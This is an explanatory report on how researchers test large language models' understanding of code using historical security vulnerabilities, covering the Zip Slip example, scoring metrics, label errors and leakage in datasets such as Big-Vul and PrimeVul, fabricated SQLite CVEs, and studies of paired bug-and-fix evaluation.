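# Measuring how well AI models understand code with historical security vulnerabilities

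## Security bugs as a test of whether a model understands code

A security vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker read, alter or disable something they should not have access to. Developers repair thousands of these flaws every year and publish the repairs. Since about 2020, researchers have used these repaired bugs to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They give the model a piece of code from before the repair and ask whether it contains a vulnerability, and sometimes also where and why. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025, 106 of them from 2024. Most often the model's task is to classify the code, in the simplest case as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

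Such a label is easy to score, but a correct one is harder to interpret because a model can reach it without working out what the code does. The bugs, their fixes and the articles explaining them are public, and developers train models on much of the public web, so a model may have already seen the answer.

### The public record of a bug

The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, gives each one an identifier and a record, and "CVE" can refer to either. Kaniewski and colleagues count more than 40,000 CVEs from 2024. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A condition with no effect on security should not count. A calculator that rounds wrongly has a bug, but the bug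 is a vulnerability only if it lets somebody do what the product's security policy forbids.

The same rules require a record to include an affected or possibly affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and at least one public reference, which must be online by the time the record is published. This matters for testing models because every CVE published under the current rules comes with text that can end up in training data along with the code.

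Records generally classify the type of flaw using the CWE catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE is a kind of mistake that many products share, whereas a CVE is one bug in one product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes four levels of generality, from "pillar" through "class" and "base" down to "variant". The most important type in this section is path traversal, in which outside input makes a program access a file outside the folder it should stay in. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the entry for path traversal, lists a broader class about wrongly resolved names (CWE-706) as its parent and two narrower types, for relative and absolute paths (CWE-23 and CWE-36), as its children. This hierarchy complicates marking because a model may answer CWE-23 where the record has CWE-22, and a scorer who demands an exact match will count that as an error even though the more specific answer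 may well be correct.

A commit is a saved change to a project's source code, and a fix commit is one that removes a vulnerability. The code just before and just after a fix commit forms a vulnerable–patched pair. A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or nothing.

In principle, the training cutoff separates bugs that may be in a model's training data from bugs that cannot be. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used the cutoff as a natural experiment on programming puzzles. It also distinguished contamination from memorisation, which people often confuse. Contamination means that the test item, or something close to it, was in the training data. Memorisation means that the resulting model can reproduce that material, which contamination does not guarantee.

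A single cutoff date may not show exactly where a model's training data ends. Roberts and colleagues noted that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff. Developers also publish more than one kind of date. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a product page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives February 2025 as the date through which Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to July 2025 for the same model. A researcher who relied on the first date would wrongly assume the model could not have seen a bug from April 2025.

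### Why researchers use old bugs

Proving that a program has no vulnerability is usually infeasible, so nobody can write an answer key for arbitrary code. An old bug already supplies most of a key, because experts have confirmed that the flaw is real and the fix shows where it is. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues built their test items this way in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* Each item consists of a project's repository, a commit that contains the vulnerability, the fix commits, and the list of methods (named blocks of code) that the fix changed, which serves as the correct answer. The model receives the full text of the affected files and has to name the methods that need repair.

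The historical fix is an imperfect answer key. If method B calls a faulty method A, a developer can often repair the problem in either method, as Dozono and colleagues acknowledge, so the fix marks only one of several valid places. Some labels that researchers derive from fix commits are also wrong.

Another reason to test understanding with security bugs is that the vulnerable and safe versions of the code may differ by a single condition and behave identically on ordinary input. To tell them apart, a reader has to think about an input that never occurs in normal use.

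### The Zip Slip bug

CVE-2018-1002201 is a convenient example because it is short and was patched long ago. It affects zt-zip, a Java library for handling zip archives. Each file in an archive has a name, which may include folders. To unpack the archive, a program joins each name to the path of an output folder and writes the file there. In a path, two dots ("..") stand for the parent folder, so a name containing them can make the program write a file outside the output folder, where the user never intended it to go.

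The security company Snyk privately reported the bug to the makers of zt-zip in April 2018. According to Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, the company found this kind of bug in thousands of projects and made it public on 5 June 2018 under the name Zip Slip. The CVE Program published *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018) on 25 July. The record classifies the bug as CWE-22, lists all versions of zt-zip before 1.13 as affected, and links to five public pages, including the fix commit.

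Dozono and colleagues reprint the method in question, `process`, with the repair marked. Reduced to its outline, it does this:

```
name = the entry's name inside the archive, after some mapping
file = output folder joined with name
    (added by the fix)
    if name contains ".." and file really lies outside
    the output folder: stop with an error
write the entry's contents to file
```

A path that starts with the output folder's name can still lead outside that folder once the operating system resolves any `..` in it. The fix therefore compares canonical paths, meaning paths in their single, fully resolved form. In an example from MITRE's glossary, `../xyz` resolves to `/users/xyz` when the current folder is `/users/cwe`.

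The added condition is false for every well-behaved archive, so the old and new versions behave identically on those archives. Patched code may still be unsafe. Four years later, the GitHub user JLLeitschuh (2022) proposed another repair to the same project in *Fix Zip Slip Vulnerability*, on the ground that a guard was missing or insufficient.

### Three ways to answer "vulnerable"

Suppose a model correctly labels the old version of `process` "vulnerable". It could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

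The answer may have come from memory of the advisory. The file path contains the maker's name, and the class is `ZipUtil`. Descriptions of the bug have been online since 2018, and the earliest training cutoff among the five models that Dozono and colleagues tested was October 2023. Even the harder question, which method is at fault, has a published answer. OSV's *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018), an entry in an open vulnerability database, links to the fix commit and lists the file and the function, `process`. A model trained on such text could answer from the project's name without reading the code.

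A model may also be reacting to how the code looks. According to Snyk, Java had no central library for high-level work with archives, so programmers wrote their own vulnerable snippets and shared them on sites such as Stack Overflow. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* warns that Java's standard zip package does not check entry names either. Hand-written Java code that unpacks an archive is therefore suspect, and a model may predict the label fairly well just by recognizing such code. This shortcut does not show whether the particular code is vulnerable.

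The third way is to trace the file name through the code. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, which covers a widely used static analyser (a program that searches code for bugs without running it), describes the pattern to look for: an unrestricted name from the archive becomes part of a path, and a file operation then uses that path. `process` takes the name from the archive entry, passes it through a mapping, joins it to the output folder's path and writes the file there. The last step is to check whether anything along that route stops a name that leads outside the folder. Only the condition added in the new version does. This is the only one of the three ways that depends on what the code does, and it would work equally well on a library that nobody has written about.

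Changing the question can sometimes separate these cases when a single label cannot. A model that reacts to archive-handling code will also answer "vulnerable" for the patched version, because the archive handling is still there. A model that relies on the project's name may do worse once everything is renamed.

Neither check is conclusive. The fix is as public as the bug, so a model could have memorised both versions. The patched version also adds an error message for files that would end up outside the output directory, and a model could take that message as a sign that the code is safe without checking whether the condition above it is correct.

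### Understanding as behaviour

These tests measure a model's behaviour and cannot show whether anything inside it deserves the word "understanding". "Semantic" understanding, which concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, therefore comes down to five observable behaviours. A model can also imitate each of them by an easier method.

1. The model tells the bug from its fix, calling the first vulnerable and the second not. Researchers test this by scoring the two versions as a pair. Memory of the fix commit would produce the same result.
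2. The model gives the same answer after a semantics-preserving edit, such as a new variable name or an added comment. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything does this perfectly.
3. The model locates the fault. Where only one method in a file touches archives, a guess may be enough.
4. The model gives the right cause. For Zip Slip the right cause is path traversal, which is also the stock thing to say about any code that unpacks a zip file.
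5. The model does all this on code that was not in its training data. New code may still contain a copy of an old snippet, as the spread of Zip Slip shows.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, list three signs that a model given extra training on labelled vulnerabilities lacks understanding. The first is that it scores well when the safe examples are unrelated functions but collapses when they are the patched versions of the vulnerable ones. The second is that its accuracy depends on how much text the fix changed, and the third is that its predictions get worse after edits that leave the security logic alone. The second sign is weak evidence by itself, because in the five models they trained without written-out reasoning, the rank correlation was statistically detectable but below 0.1.

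A test should check the cause a model gives for a bug, because a model can correctly call code vulnerable for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a C function whose real flaw is a call to `strncpy`, a routine for copying text, that reads past the end of its data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable but blamed a different call, `sprintf`, and praised the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed that report would have repaired the wrong line and left the bug in place. Across the ten models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. The share may well be lower for today's strongest models, which are newer than any of these, but measuring it requires checking their reasoning as well as their verdicts.

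*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that models can correctly answer "keystone" questions, which would normally show that a person has grasped a concept, without grasping the concept themselves. A good result on any one of the five behaviours is therefore evidence of understanding, not proof. Good results on several are stronger evidence, because a strategy that fakes one behaviour tends to fail at another. For example, a model that always answers "vulnerable" is perfectly stable under edits but cannot tell a bug from its fix.

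A failing score can also mislead. If the patched function contains a second, unrecorded flaw, a model that still calls it vulnerable is correct but is marked wrong because the answer key lists the function as safe.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Most published scores come from four counts. Take an invented test with 50 vulnerable functions and the 50 patched versions of the same functions:

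| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 vulnerable functions | 35 true positives (TP) | 15 false negatives (FN) |
| 50 patched functions | 20 false positives (FP) | 30 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed bug. Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the model reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct:

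$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{35}{50} = 70\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{35}{55} \approx 64\%$$

The two pull against each other, since a model that reports more freely will usually catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{70}{105} \approx 0.67$$

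A rule that answers "vulnerable" every time would also have an F1 of 0.67 on this test, the same as the model, with 100% recall and 50% precision. The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so correctly recognising a fix earns no credit. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does separate the two, at 65% for the model and 50% for the rule. Lu and colleagues describe F1 as the usual measure in existing benchmarks, and an F1 score reported on its own is hard to interpret without knowing what the always-"vulnerable" rule would have scored. Precision also depends on how many of the functions are vulnerable. Half are in this test, but hardly any are in a real project, where false alarms would lower precision far more.

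The four counts also depend on what the researcher accepts as a correct report. Dozono and colleagues counted a true positive if the model named at least one method that the fix changed, a criterion they call lenient. Each additional reported vulnerability that involved none of those methods counted as a false positive, even if it was a real flaw that nobody had recorded. All of their items contained a vulnerability, so there were no true negatives.

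Lu and colleagues were stricter about reasons. When a model correctly called a function vulnerable but gave the wrong cause, they counted a false negative, as if the model had missed the bug. If 10 of the 35 true positives in the table had the wrong cause, this rule would leave 25. Recall would fall from 70% to 50% and F1 from 0.67 to 0.53, even though the model's verdicts were the same.

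## How vulnerability records become labelled test items

Recall, precision and F1 are reliable only if the test labels are correct. In most large sets of historical vulnerabilities, a script assigned the labels by following CVE records to their fix commits and labelling each function according to whether the commit had changed it. Having experts read the code instead is slow, which limits a dataset's size. SVEN, the most accurate of the older datasets, is hand-checked but has only about 1,600 functions and nine types of weakness. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) examined the larger datasets and found that in some of them most of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong.

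By Ding and colleagues' count, four of those datasets (Devign, Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul) supplied training and test data for more than ten detection models. They are no longer current, but many published scores are based on them, and newer datasets reuse their commits.

### From a CVE record to a label

The details vary from one dataset to the next, but the usual procedure is this:

1. Collect CVE records or entries from bug trackers, and keep those that lead to a fix commit.
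2. Extract every function that the commit changed, as it stood before and after.
3. Label the "before" versions vulnerable. Label the "after" versions safe, along with the functions that the commit left alone.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Divide the functions into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which supplies its score. A smaller third set usually serves for tuning.

The script's labels are sensible for Zip Slip, because the flaw was in `process` and the fix added its check there. If the developer had also tidied up a logging function in the same commit, the script would have labelled the old version of that function as vulnerable too.

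### Wrong "vulnerable" labels

Developers often make extra changes in a fix commit. Some are unrelated to the flaw, such as new spacing or a new feature. Others follow from the repair. For example, if the repaired function now needs an extra argument, every function that calls it has to change too. Some flaws also arise only from several functions together, none of which is vulnerable when read alone.

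To measure how often the labels are wrong, Ding and colleagues drew 50 "vulnerable" functions at random from a dataset. Three team members, including a senior security expert, read each function before and after the commit, along with the commit message, the CVE and any developer discussion, and decided by majority vote whether the label was correct. For Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, the team used figures from an earlier audit with the same criteria in *DiverseVul* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name. The table also includes PrimeVul, the dataset Ding and colleagues built in response.

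| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 0.6% |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| SVEN | 94% | not measured |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule | 0% |

The audit's samples are too small to rank PrimeVul against SVEN. A result of 92% means 46 functions out of 50, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The gap between 92% and 25%, however, is too large for sampling error to explain. The audit is also not independent, because PrimeVul assessed its own labels.

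Devign's labels were often wrong, even though it recruited people to decide which commits were related to security. Many of the commits they chose did not fix a vulnerability. Like Big-Vul's script, Devign then labelled every function in the chosen commits vulnerable.

PrimeVul uses the same raw material as the older datasets, except Devign, but labels a function vulnerable only if it meets one of two stricter rules. The first rule requires that the function be the only one the fix commit changed. The second requires that the function be named in the description from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds analysis to CVE records, or that the description mention the function's file and the commit change no other function in that file. PrimeVul excludes commits in which no function meets either rule. The resulting dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800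 safe functions from 755 projects, all in C or C++.

This accuracy makes the sample less representative. PrimeVul usually excludes a bug whose repair touches five functions unless the description names the right one, so it probably over-represents bugs that a developer can fix in one place.

Other teams have tried to judge the changes one by one. For *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) had two reviewers inspect 1,020 samples of Linux kernel code and remove edits unrelated to security. The reviewers kept 834 samples from 417 CVEs. They rejected the rest, nearly a fifth of the total, for reasons such as a purely cosmetic change or missing surrounding code.

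*CleanVul* (2024) replaced the reviewers with rules and a language model that picks out the functions a commit actually repaired. The evidence that this works is indirect. Models trained on CleanVul reached 58.09% accuracy on PrimeVul's test, against 57.19% for models trained on PrimeVul itself. A gap of less than one point is weak evidence that the individual labels are right. Using a language model to label test items is also risky when the test will be used on similar models, since both may misread the same code.

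Checking each label by two independent methods is safer, as in *VICBench* (2026). Each item requires identifying the commit that introduced a vulnerability, which is harder to find than the fix. One author, a programmer with nine years' experience, traced all 100 cases by hand while an AI agent procedure traced them separately, and the team then resolved the disagreements. The usual shortcut is to find the lines that the fix deleted and look up who wrote them. It fails when a fix only adds lines, as the Zip Slip repair did, because there are no deleted lines to trace. In such cases, the annotator had to work out from the program's logic when the code became unsafe.

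### Copies and leaks between the two sets

If the same function is in both the training set and the test set, a model can answer correctly by repeating the label it saw in training. Almost one in five vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes also appeared in the training set.

DiverseVul removed duplicates, but 3.3% duplicates remained. It compared functions by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and one extra space changes the fingerprint completely. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues stripped out spaces, tabs and line breaks before computing the hash, which reduced exact copies to zero. A snippet pasted into another project with one variable renamed would still have a different hash, so both versions would stay in.

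Random splitting causes a subtler leak. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In the first, the patched version of a function is in the training set and its vulnerable version is in the test set, so the model is trained on the repair before it is tested on the bug. In the second, developers repair the same mistake in many functions at once, and the split puts nearly identical repairs in both sets. This happened with one commit to QEMU, a program that emulates computers.

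PrimeVul therefore split its samples by commit date. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% the tuning set and the newest 10% the test set, with functions from the same commit kept together. Li and colleagues pointed out that a split can also leave a rare type of weakness almost entirely on one side, so they grouped PrimeVul's functions by CWE type and split each group by date. This keeps the mix of types stable, but the dividing date differs between types, so a model may train on bugs of one type that are newer than the test bugs of another.

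No split of either sort helps if a model read the whole dataset, test set included, during its original training.

### From Big-Vul to PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues trained five open models on Big-Vul, and all five scored well on Big-Vul's own test, with F1 between 63% and 68%. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, scored highest, at 68.26%, but the same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul's test.

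Researchers often cite this fall, but it combines the effects of training on Big-Vul's faulty labels and testing on different data. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%. The fairer comparison is between 68% and 18%, which is still a very large drop. The other four models scored between 19% and 22%.

Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls as vulnerable functions become rarer, and only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%) are vulnerable. A rule that always answers "vulnerable" would score 67% on a balanced test but only about 5% here, which is still higher than the 3.09%. Rarity cannot alone explain a fall of this size, though. A hypothetical detector that catches 70% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones would have an F1 of 68% on a test where 5.4% of the functions are vulnerable, and 58% on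 one where 2.7% are.

The rest must come from better labels, the removal of copies, the split by date, or a mixture of these. PrimeVul changed all three at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Models trained on Big-Vul may have learned, in part, to recognise functions that developers edit often, which would raise their scores on a test whose labels record which functions a commit changed.

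Accuracy did not show how poorly StarCoder2 detected vulnerabilities in PrimeVul. The model classified 97.09% of the test functions correctly in the run where its F1 was 3.09%, but answering "not vulnerable" every time would have given an accuracy of 97.3%.

The models in this experiment are from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4, the strongest in the study, did no better than guessing at telling bugs from their fixes. Today's models are far more capable, so the 18% doesn't show how well they would do. It is still a good reason to distrust a high F1 on Big-Vul in an older paper.

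### "Safe" labels and weakness types

The audits checked only functions labelled "vulnerable". PrimeVul also has 228,800 "safe" functions, about 33 for each vulnerable one. A function counts as safe if it is the repaired version of a vulnerable function or if the fix commit did not touch it, and nobody checked these functions for other bugs.

Some of them surely contain bugs, as JLLeitschuh's later proposal to repair zt-zip again suggests. The labelling rules can also produce contradictory labels. In Big-Vul, Ding and colleagues found identical functions with opposite labels, appearing once as the version before a commit and once as the version after. No one knows how often a model loses points for reporting a real but unrecorded bug, and the problem grows as models improve, since stronger models will find more of these bugs.

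Many tests also ask for the type of weakness and use the CWE number in the vulnerability record as the answer, so a model that names the correct weakness is marked wrong if the record is mislabelled. Zibaeirad and Vieira compared their kernel bugs with three widely used training sets, PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul, and reported a wrong type in about 31% of the overlapping samples.

Types also go out of date. In the part of Zibaeirad and Vieira's collection that covers bugs up to 2024, 12.1% of the pairs had a CWE number that MITRE no longer allows for classifying vulnerabilities. They moved these pairs into a category called "other". MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 of the CWE list on 28 October, with structural changes. A dataset keeps the types it copied from the records until somebody updates it. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* describes BenchVul, a benchmark whose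 builders merged seven public datasets, removed duplicates within and between them, and replaced the old types with those in current NVD records.

### When one function is not enough

A correctly labelled test item can still be unfair if the code given to the model does not contain the evidence for the label. Zibaeirad and Vieira give the example of CVE-2024-41010, a "use-after-free" bug in the Linux kernel. Use-after-free means that a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

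The function `ingress_init`, in the file `sch_ingress.c`, has to record that a certain data structure is in use. It does so by setting a field named `miniq_active` to true. Read by itself, that looks fine. The definition of the field is in another file, `tcx.h`, and the fix changed both places:

```
tcx.h           before:  miniq_active is either true or false
                after:   miniq_active is a whole number

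sch_ingress.c   before:  set miniq_active to true
                after:   add 1 to miniq_active
```

The old field could show that the structure was in use, but not how many users it had. If there are two users, the first to finish sets the field to false, and the kernel can then release the memory while the second is still using it. With a counter, the number drops from two to one, so the kernel keeps the memory.

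The usual procedure would keep only the lower half of this fix, because a field definition is not a function. The test item would then be the old `ingress_init` with the label "vulnerable". That code alone doesn't contain enough information to reveal the vulnerability, so a model that answers "not vulnerable" has read it sensibly but gets no credit. A model that answers "vulnerable" may have guessed, remembered the CVE, or known from its training how the kernel defines that field. Asking for the reason would help to expose a guess, but would not show whether the model remembered the CVE or knew the field's definition.

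Stricter labelling does not solve this. PrimeVul's first rule counts changed functions, so a commit that altered one function and one definition elsewhere would pass it. Zibaeirad and Vieira put interacting functions and the definitions they need into a single item. In their set of older bugs, an item spans 1.5 files and two functions on average, so the context needed is often small. But they left out cases where they could not reliably reconstruct the missing code, which probably include the bugs that depend on the most distant parts of the kernel.

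Context can also disappear after the item is finished. Many of the smaller models accept only a limited length of text, so the software that feeds them cuts off the end of a long function. If the flaw was in the removed part, the model receives harmless code labelled "vulnerable". Li and colleagues found that this truncation causes a substantial number of label errors, which earlier studies had overlooked, and disrupts training.

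Tests in which an AI agent works on a whole project avoid the missing-file problem. In September, the evaluation company Collinear AI (2026) announced one such test, CWE-bench, with 100 repair tasks covering 54 types of weakness. According to its press release, the company applies known vulnerabilities to known open-source projects. In one task, three of four leading agents received no credit because they repaired the code paths described in public write-ups but missed one that the builders had added. Builders who insert a flaw themselves know where it is without having to infer its location from a commit, but they still cannot rule out other flaws nearby. These figures describe the first version. A second version followed in November, and *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) presents it as an improvement in coverage, quality and transparency.

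### CVEs for bugs that never existed

Every step so far depends on the CVE record describing a real bug, but in July 2026 several dozen records did not. On 29 July the developer of SQLite, a widely used database program, warned users about a wave of fictitious reports. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) wrote that nobody had yet checked them all, but that a random sample contained no valid ones.

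A day later, the software security company JFrog published its own check, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026). Berger reports that 54 of 55 advisories from one GitHub account were complete fabrications and the other described a real bug with unverified details. The NVD had rated several of the advisories critical.

JFrog's researchers compared the claims about SQLite with the source code of the relevant versions. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that did not exist in the version it named, because SQLite's developers did not write it until 2025. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. According to a third, version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw in a particular file, but that file is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. The researchers also compiled the official releases and ran the advisories' test inputs under a tool that detects memory errors, and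 none of the inputs triggered one.

The advisories are false regardless of who wrote them, but the evidence that an AI wrote them is weaker. JFrog relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and such programs make mistakes.

The invented reports entered the public record because no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce a bug. Coopersmith (2026) explained in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other organisations that assign CVEs for software they did not write trust the requester, and often have neither the money nor the equipment to verify the claim. The CVE rules require a public reference, but these records linked back to the invented advisories. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

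Fabricated CVEs probably do little damage to datasets of the kind described above. These datasets need a fix commit for each record, and Berger lists a missing fix commit as a typical sign of a fabricated CVE, so a script would discard most such records at the first step. Tests that use the written descriptions are more exposed, as is any new dataset that copies PrimeVul's second rule, which trusts NVD descriptions because human experts have analysed them. Berger writes that the NVD largely stopped this deeper analysis in February 2024, when the number of reports became too great. PrimeVul itself is little affected because it draws on older datasets, but the same rule applied to bugs from 2025 or 2026 would rely on much less checking.

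Builders can check an item as JFrog did, by compiling the old version and running an input that should trigger the bug. They would then accept the item only if the old version fails on that input and the fixed version does not. Some recent benchmarks automate this check. It works best for memory errors in C and C++, which a standard tool can detect as the program runs. Zip Slip causes no crash or memory error, so a builder would have to write a separate check for it.

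## Telling a bug from its fix, and giving the right reason

A vulnerable–patched pair lets a researcher ask a model the same question about two almost identical pieces of code. In paired scoring, which Ding and colleagues introduced with PrimeVul, the model judges each version separately and earns credit only if it gets both right. There are four possible outcomes:

| Verdict on the old version | Verdict on the fixed version | Outcome |
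|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | safe | correct pair |
| vulnerable | vulnerable | bug caught, but false alarm on the fix |
| safe | safe | bug missed |
| safe | vulnerable | reversed pair, wrong on both |

On the earlier invented test of 50 bugs and their fixes, a rule that always answers "vulnerable" has an accuracy of 50% but no correct pairs, because it also labels every fix vulnerable (the second row).

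Models with the same accuracy can have different pair scores. The model in the same test called 35 of the 50 bugs and 20 of the 50 fixes vulnerable, for an accuracy of 65%. If all 20 false alarms were on fixes of bugs it had caught, 15 of the 50 pairs would be correct, for a pair score of 30%. If 15 of the false alarms were on fixes of bugs it had missed, 30 pairs would be correct, for a pair score of 60%.

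Tossing a coin for each verdict would get about 25% of pairs correct and reverse about 25%. A model that can tell bugs from fixes should have more correct pairs than reversed ones. The difference equals recall minus the share of fixes that the model calls vulnerable (for example, 70% − 40% = 30 points), so readers can calculate it even when a study of complete pairs doesn't publish pair scores.

In early tests on PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing. GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, got 12.94% of the pairs right and GPT-3.5 got 6.21%, while random guessing got 22.7%. GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable in 54.26% of the pairs. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results, which come from Ding and colleagues.

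GPT-4 scored below guessing because it usually gave both versions the same verdict, whereas coin tosses give them different verdicts half the time. Its precision was about 52%, which implies that it got both verdicts wrong in roughly 8% of pairs. When GPT-4 did distinguish the versions, it was right somewhat more often than wrong.

### Training on unrelated code and on fixes

One explanation for identical verdicts is that models recognise the type of code, such as memory handling or network protocols, and call all of it vulnerable. In January, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Semantic Trap*, tested this idea on models given extra training for the task. They later revised the study under the title *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*

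Their test, TrapEval, combines DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ part of CVEfixes, for a total of 24,758 vulnerable functions, 19,418 fixed versions and 392,313 other functions. They built two collections from these, both with the same vulnerable functions. The safe examples are the fixed versions in the "paired" collection and an equal number of randomly chosen other functions in the "unrelated" collection.

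Huang and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (two from the Qwen family, one Llama and two from DeepSeek) on each collection separately. They then tested every trained model on held-out functions from both. The models had to answer with one fixed sentence and could not write out any reasoning. The ranges below cover all five:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Recall | Safe functions called vulnerable |
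|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated | 79–82% | 80–84% | 20–22% |
| unrelated | paired | 56–57% | 90–97% | 87–94% |
| paired | paired | 54–59% | 62–77% | 55–64% |
| paired | unrelated | 50–53% | 66–80% | 69–80% |

About 56% of the functions in each collection are vulnerable, so a rule that always answers "vulnerable" would get about 56% accuracy and an F1 of about 72%. The models trained on unrelated functions performed almost exactly like this rule on the paired test, with an F1 between 69% and 71%.

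The same rule is a useful baseline for judging the benefits of training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder called nearly everything safe and had an F1 of 2.7% on the paired test. Training on pairs raised its F1 to 67.6%, but this overstates the improvement, since its accuracy was only 58.8%, less than three points above the rule's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models learn which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable rather than what makes a particular piece of code vulnerable. The type of code helps distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, but not a bug from its fix, because both do the same job. The models trained on unrelated functions flagged about 20% of the unrelated safe functions as vulnerable, but about 90% of the fixes, so they must have been responding to something that a bug and its fix share.

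CVE-2015-0243, a bug in the database program PostgreSQL, is an example. A function copies incoming data into a buffer piece by piece:

```
while there is still data to fetch:
    read the next piece
    copy it into the buffer
        (added by the fix)
        subtract its size from the amount still to fetch
```

Both versions copy memory inside a loop, a common setting for this kind of bug, and only the subtraction in the last line makes the code safe. Without it, the loop doesn't keep track of how much room remains and can write past the end of the buffer. Qwen3-8B called both versions vulnerable even after training.

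The audits described earlier found many wrong "vulnerable" labels in DiverseVul and CVEfixes, so many of TrapEval's vulnerable functions are probably harmless functions that a fix commit happened to edit. Such a pair contains no flaw to find, and a model may have learned which functions security commits tend to edit, a trait that both versions share along with the type of code.

The way the first version split the data is another possible cause. In the tests in the table, Huang and colleagues did not keep the old and fixed versions of a function together, so the old version of a test function could be in the training set, labelled "vulnerable". A model that had memorised it would probably call the nearly identical fix vulnerable too. The results are good evidence that these models relied on something other than the flaw, but weaker evidence that they relied on the type of code.

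Training on pairs removes the advantage of recognising the type of code, but it taught the models little about the flaws. They barely beat the constant rule on the paired test and did worse than it on the unrelated one. A model that had learned what makes code vulnerable should have done well on both.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues kept each pair together and grouped the pairs by CodeBLEU, a score of how similar two pieces of code are in text, structure and data flow, where 1 means identical. All five models, now trained on pairs, did better when the bug and its fix were less alike. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 54% on pairs scoring above 0.95 and 65% on pairs between 0.75 and 0.80. For the other four models, the gain was 6 to 12 points.

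The January version took this as confirmation that models respond mainly to the size of the textual difference. That conclusion was too strong, because a larger fix may also give a model more real evidence, and the least similar group had only 246 functions. The revised version calls the link weak. It also covers models trained to write out their reasoning, which showed no detectable link, though their lower recall could have hidden it.

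### The case for more context

Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied PrimeVul's splits, argue that much of the poor performance arises because researchers left out code that a model needs to recognise a fix. In one of their examples, CVE-2017-7875, a variable is too small to hold the length of a growing message, so the program can set aside too little memory. The fix gives the variable a larger type.

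When given only the fixed function, GPT-4o still labeled it vulnerable. Its explanation was that the code doesn't check whether a helper function, `erealloc`, returns a null pointer after failing to allocate memory. That check would be needed if `erealloc` behaved like the standard `realloc`. In this project, `erealloc` ends the program when it fails, so the problem cannot occur, but a reader could not know this from the fixed function alone.

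Li and colleagues built a test called CORRECT, with 2,000 pairs from 364 projects and 99 types of weakness. Each pair comes with the definitions it relies on, including the functions it calls and the functions those call. This added context averages 13,249 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 1,574 for the function-level code. The team tested 13 models, ranging from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 400 of the pairs.

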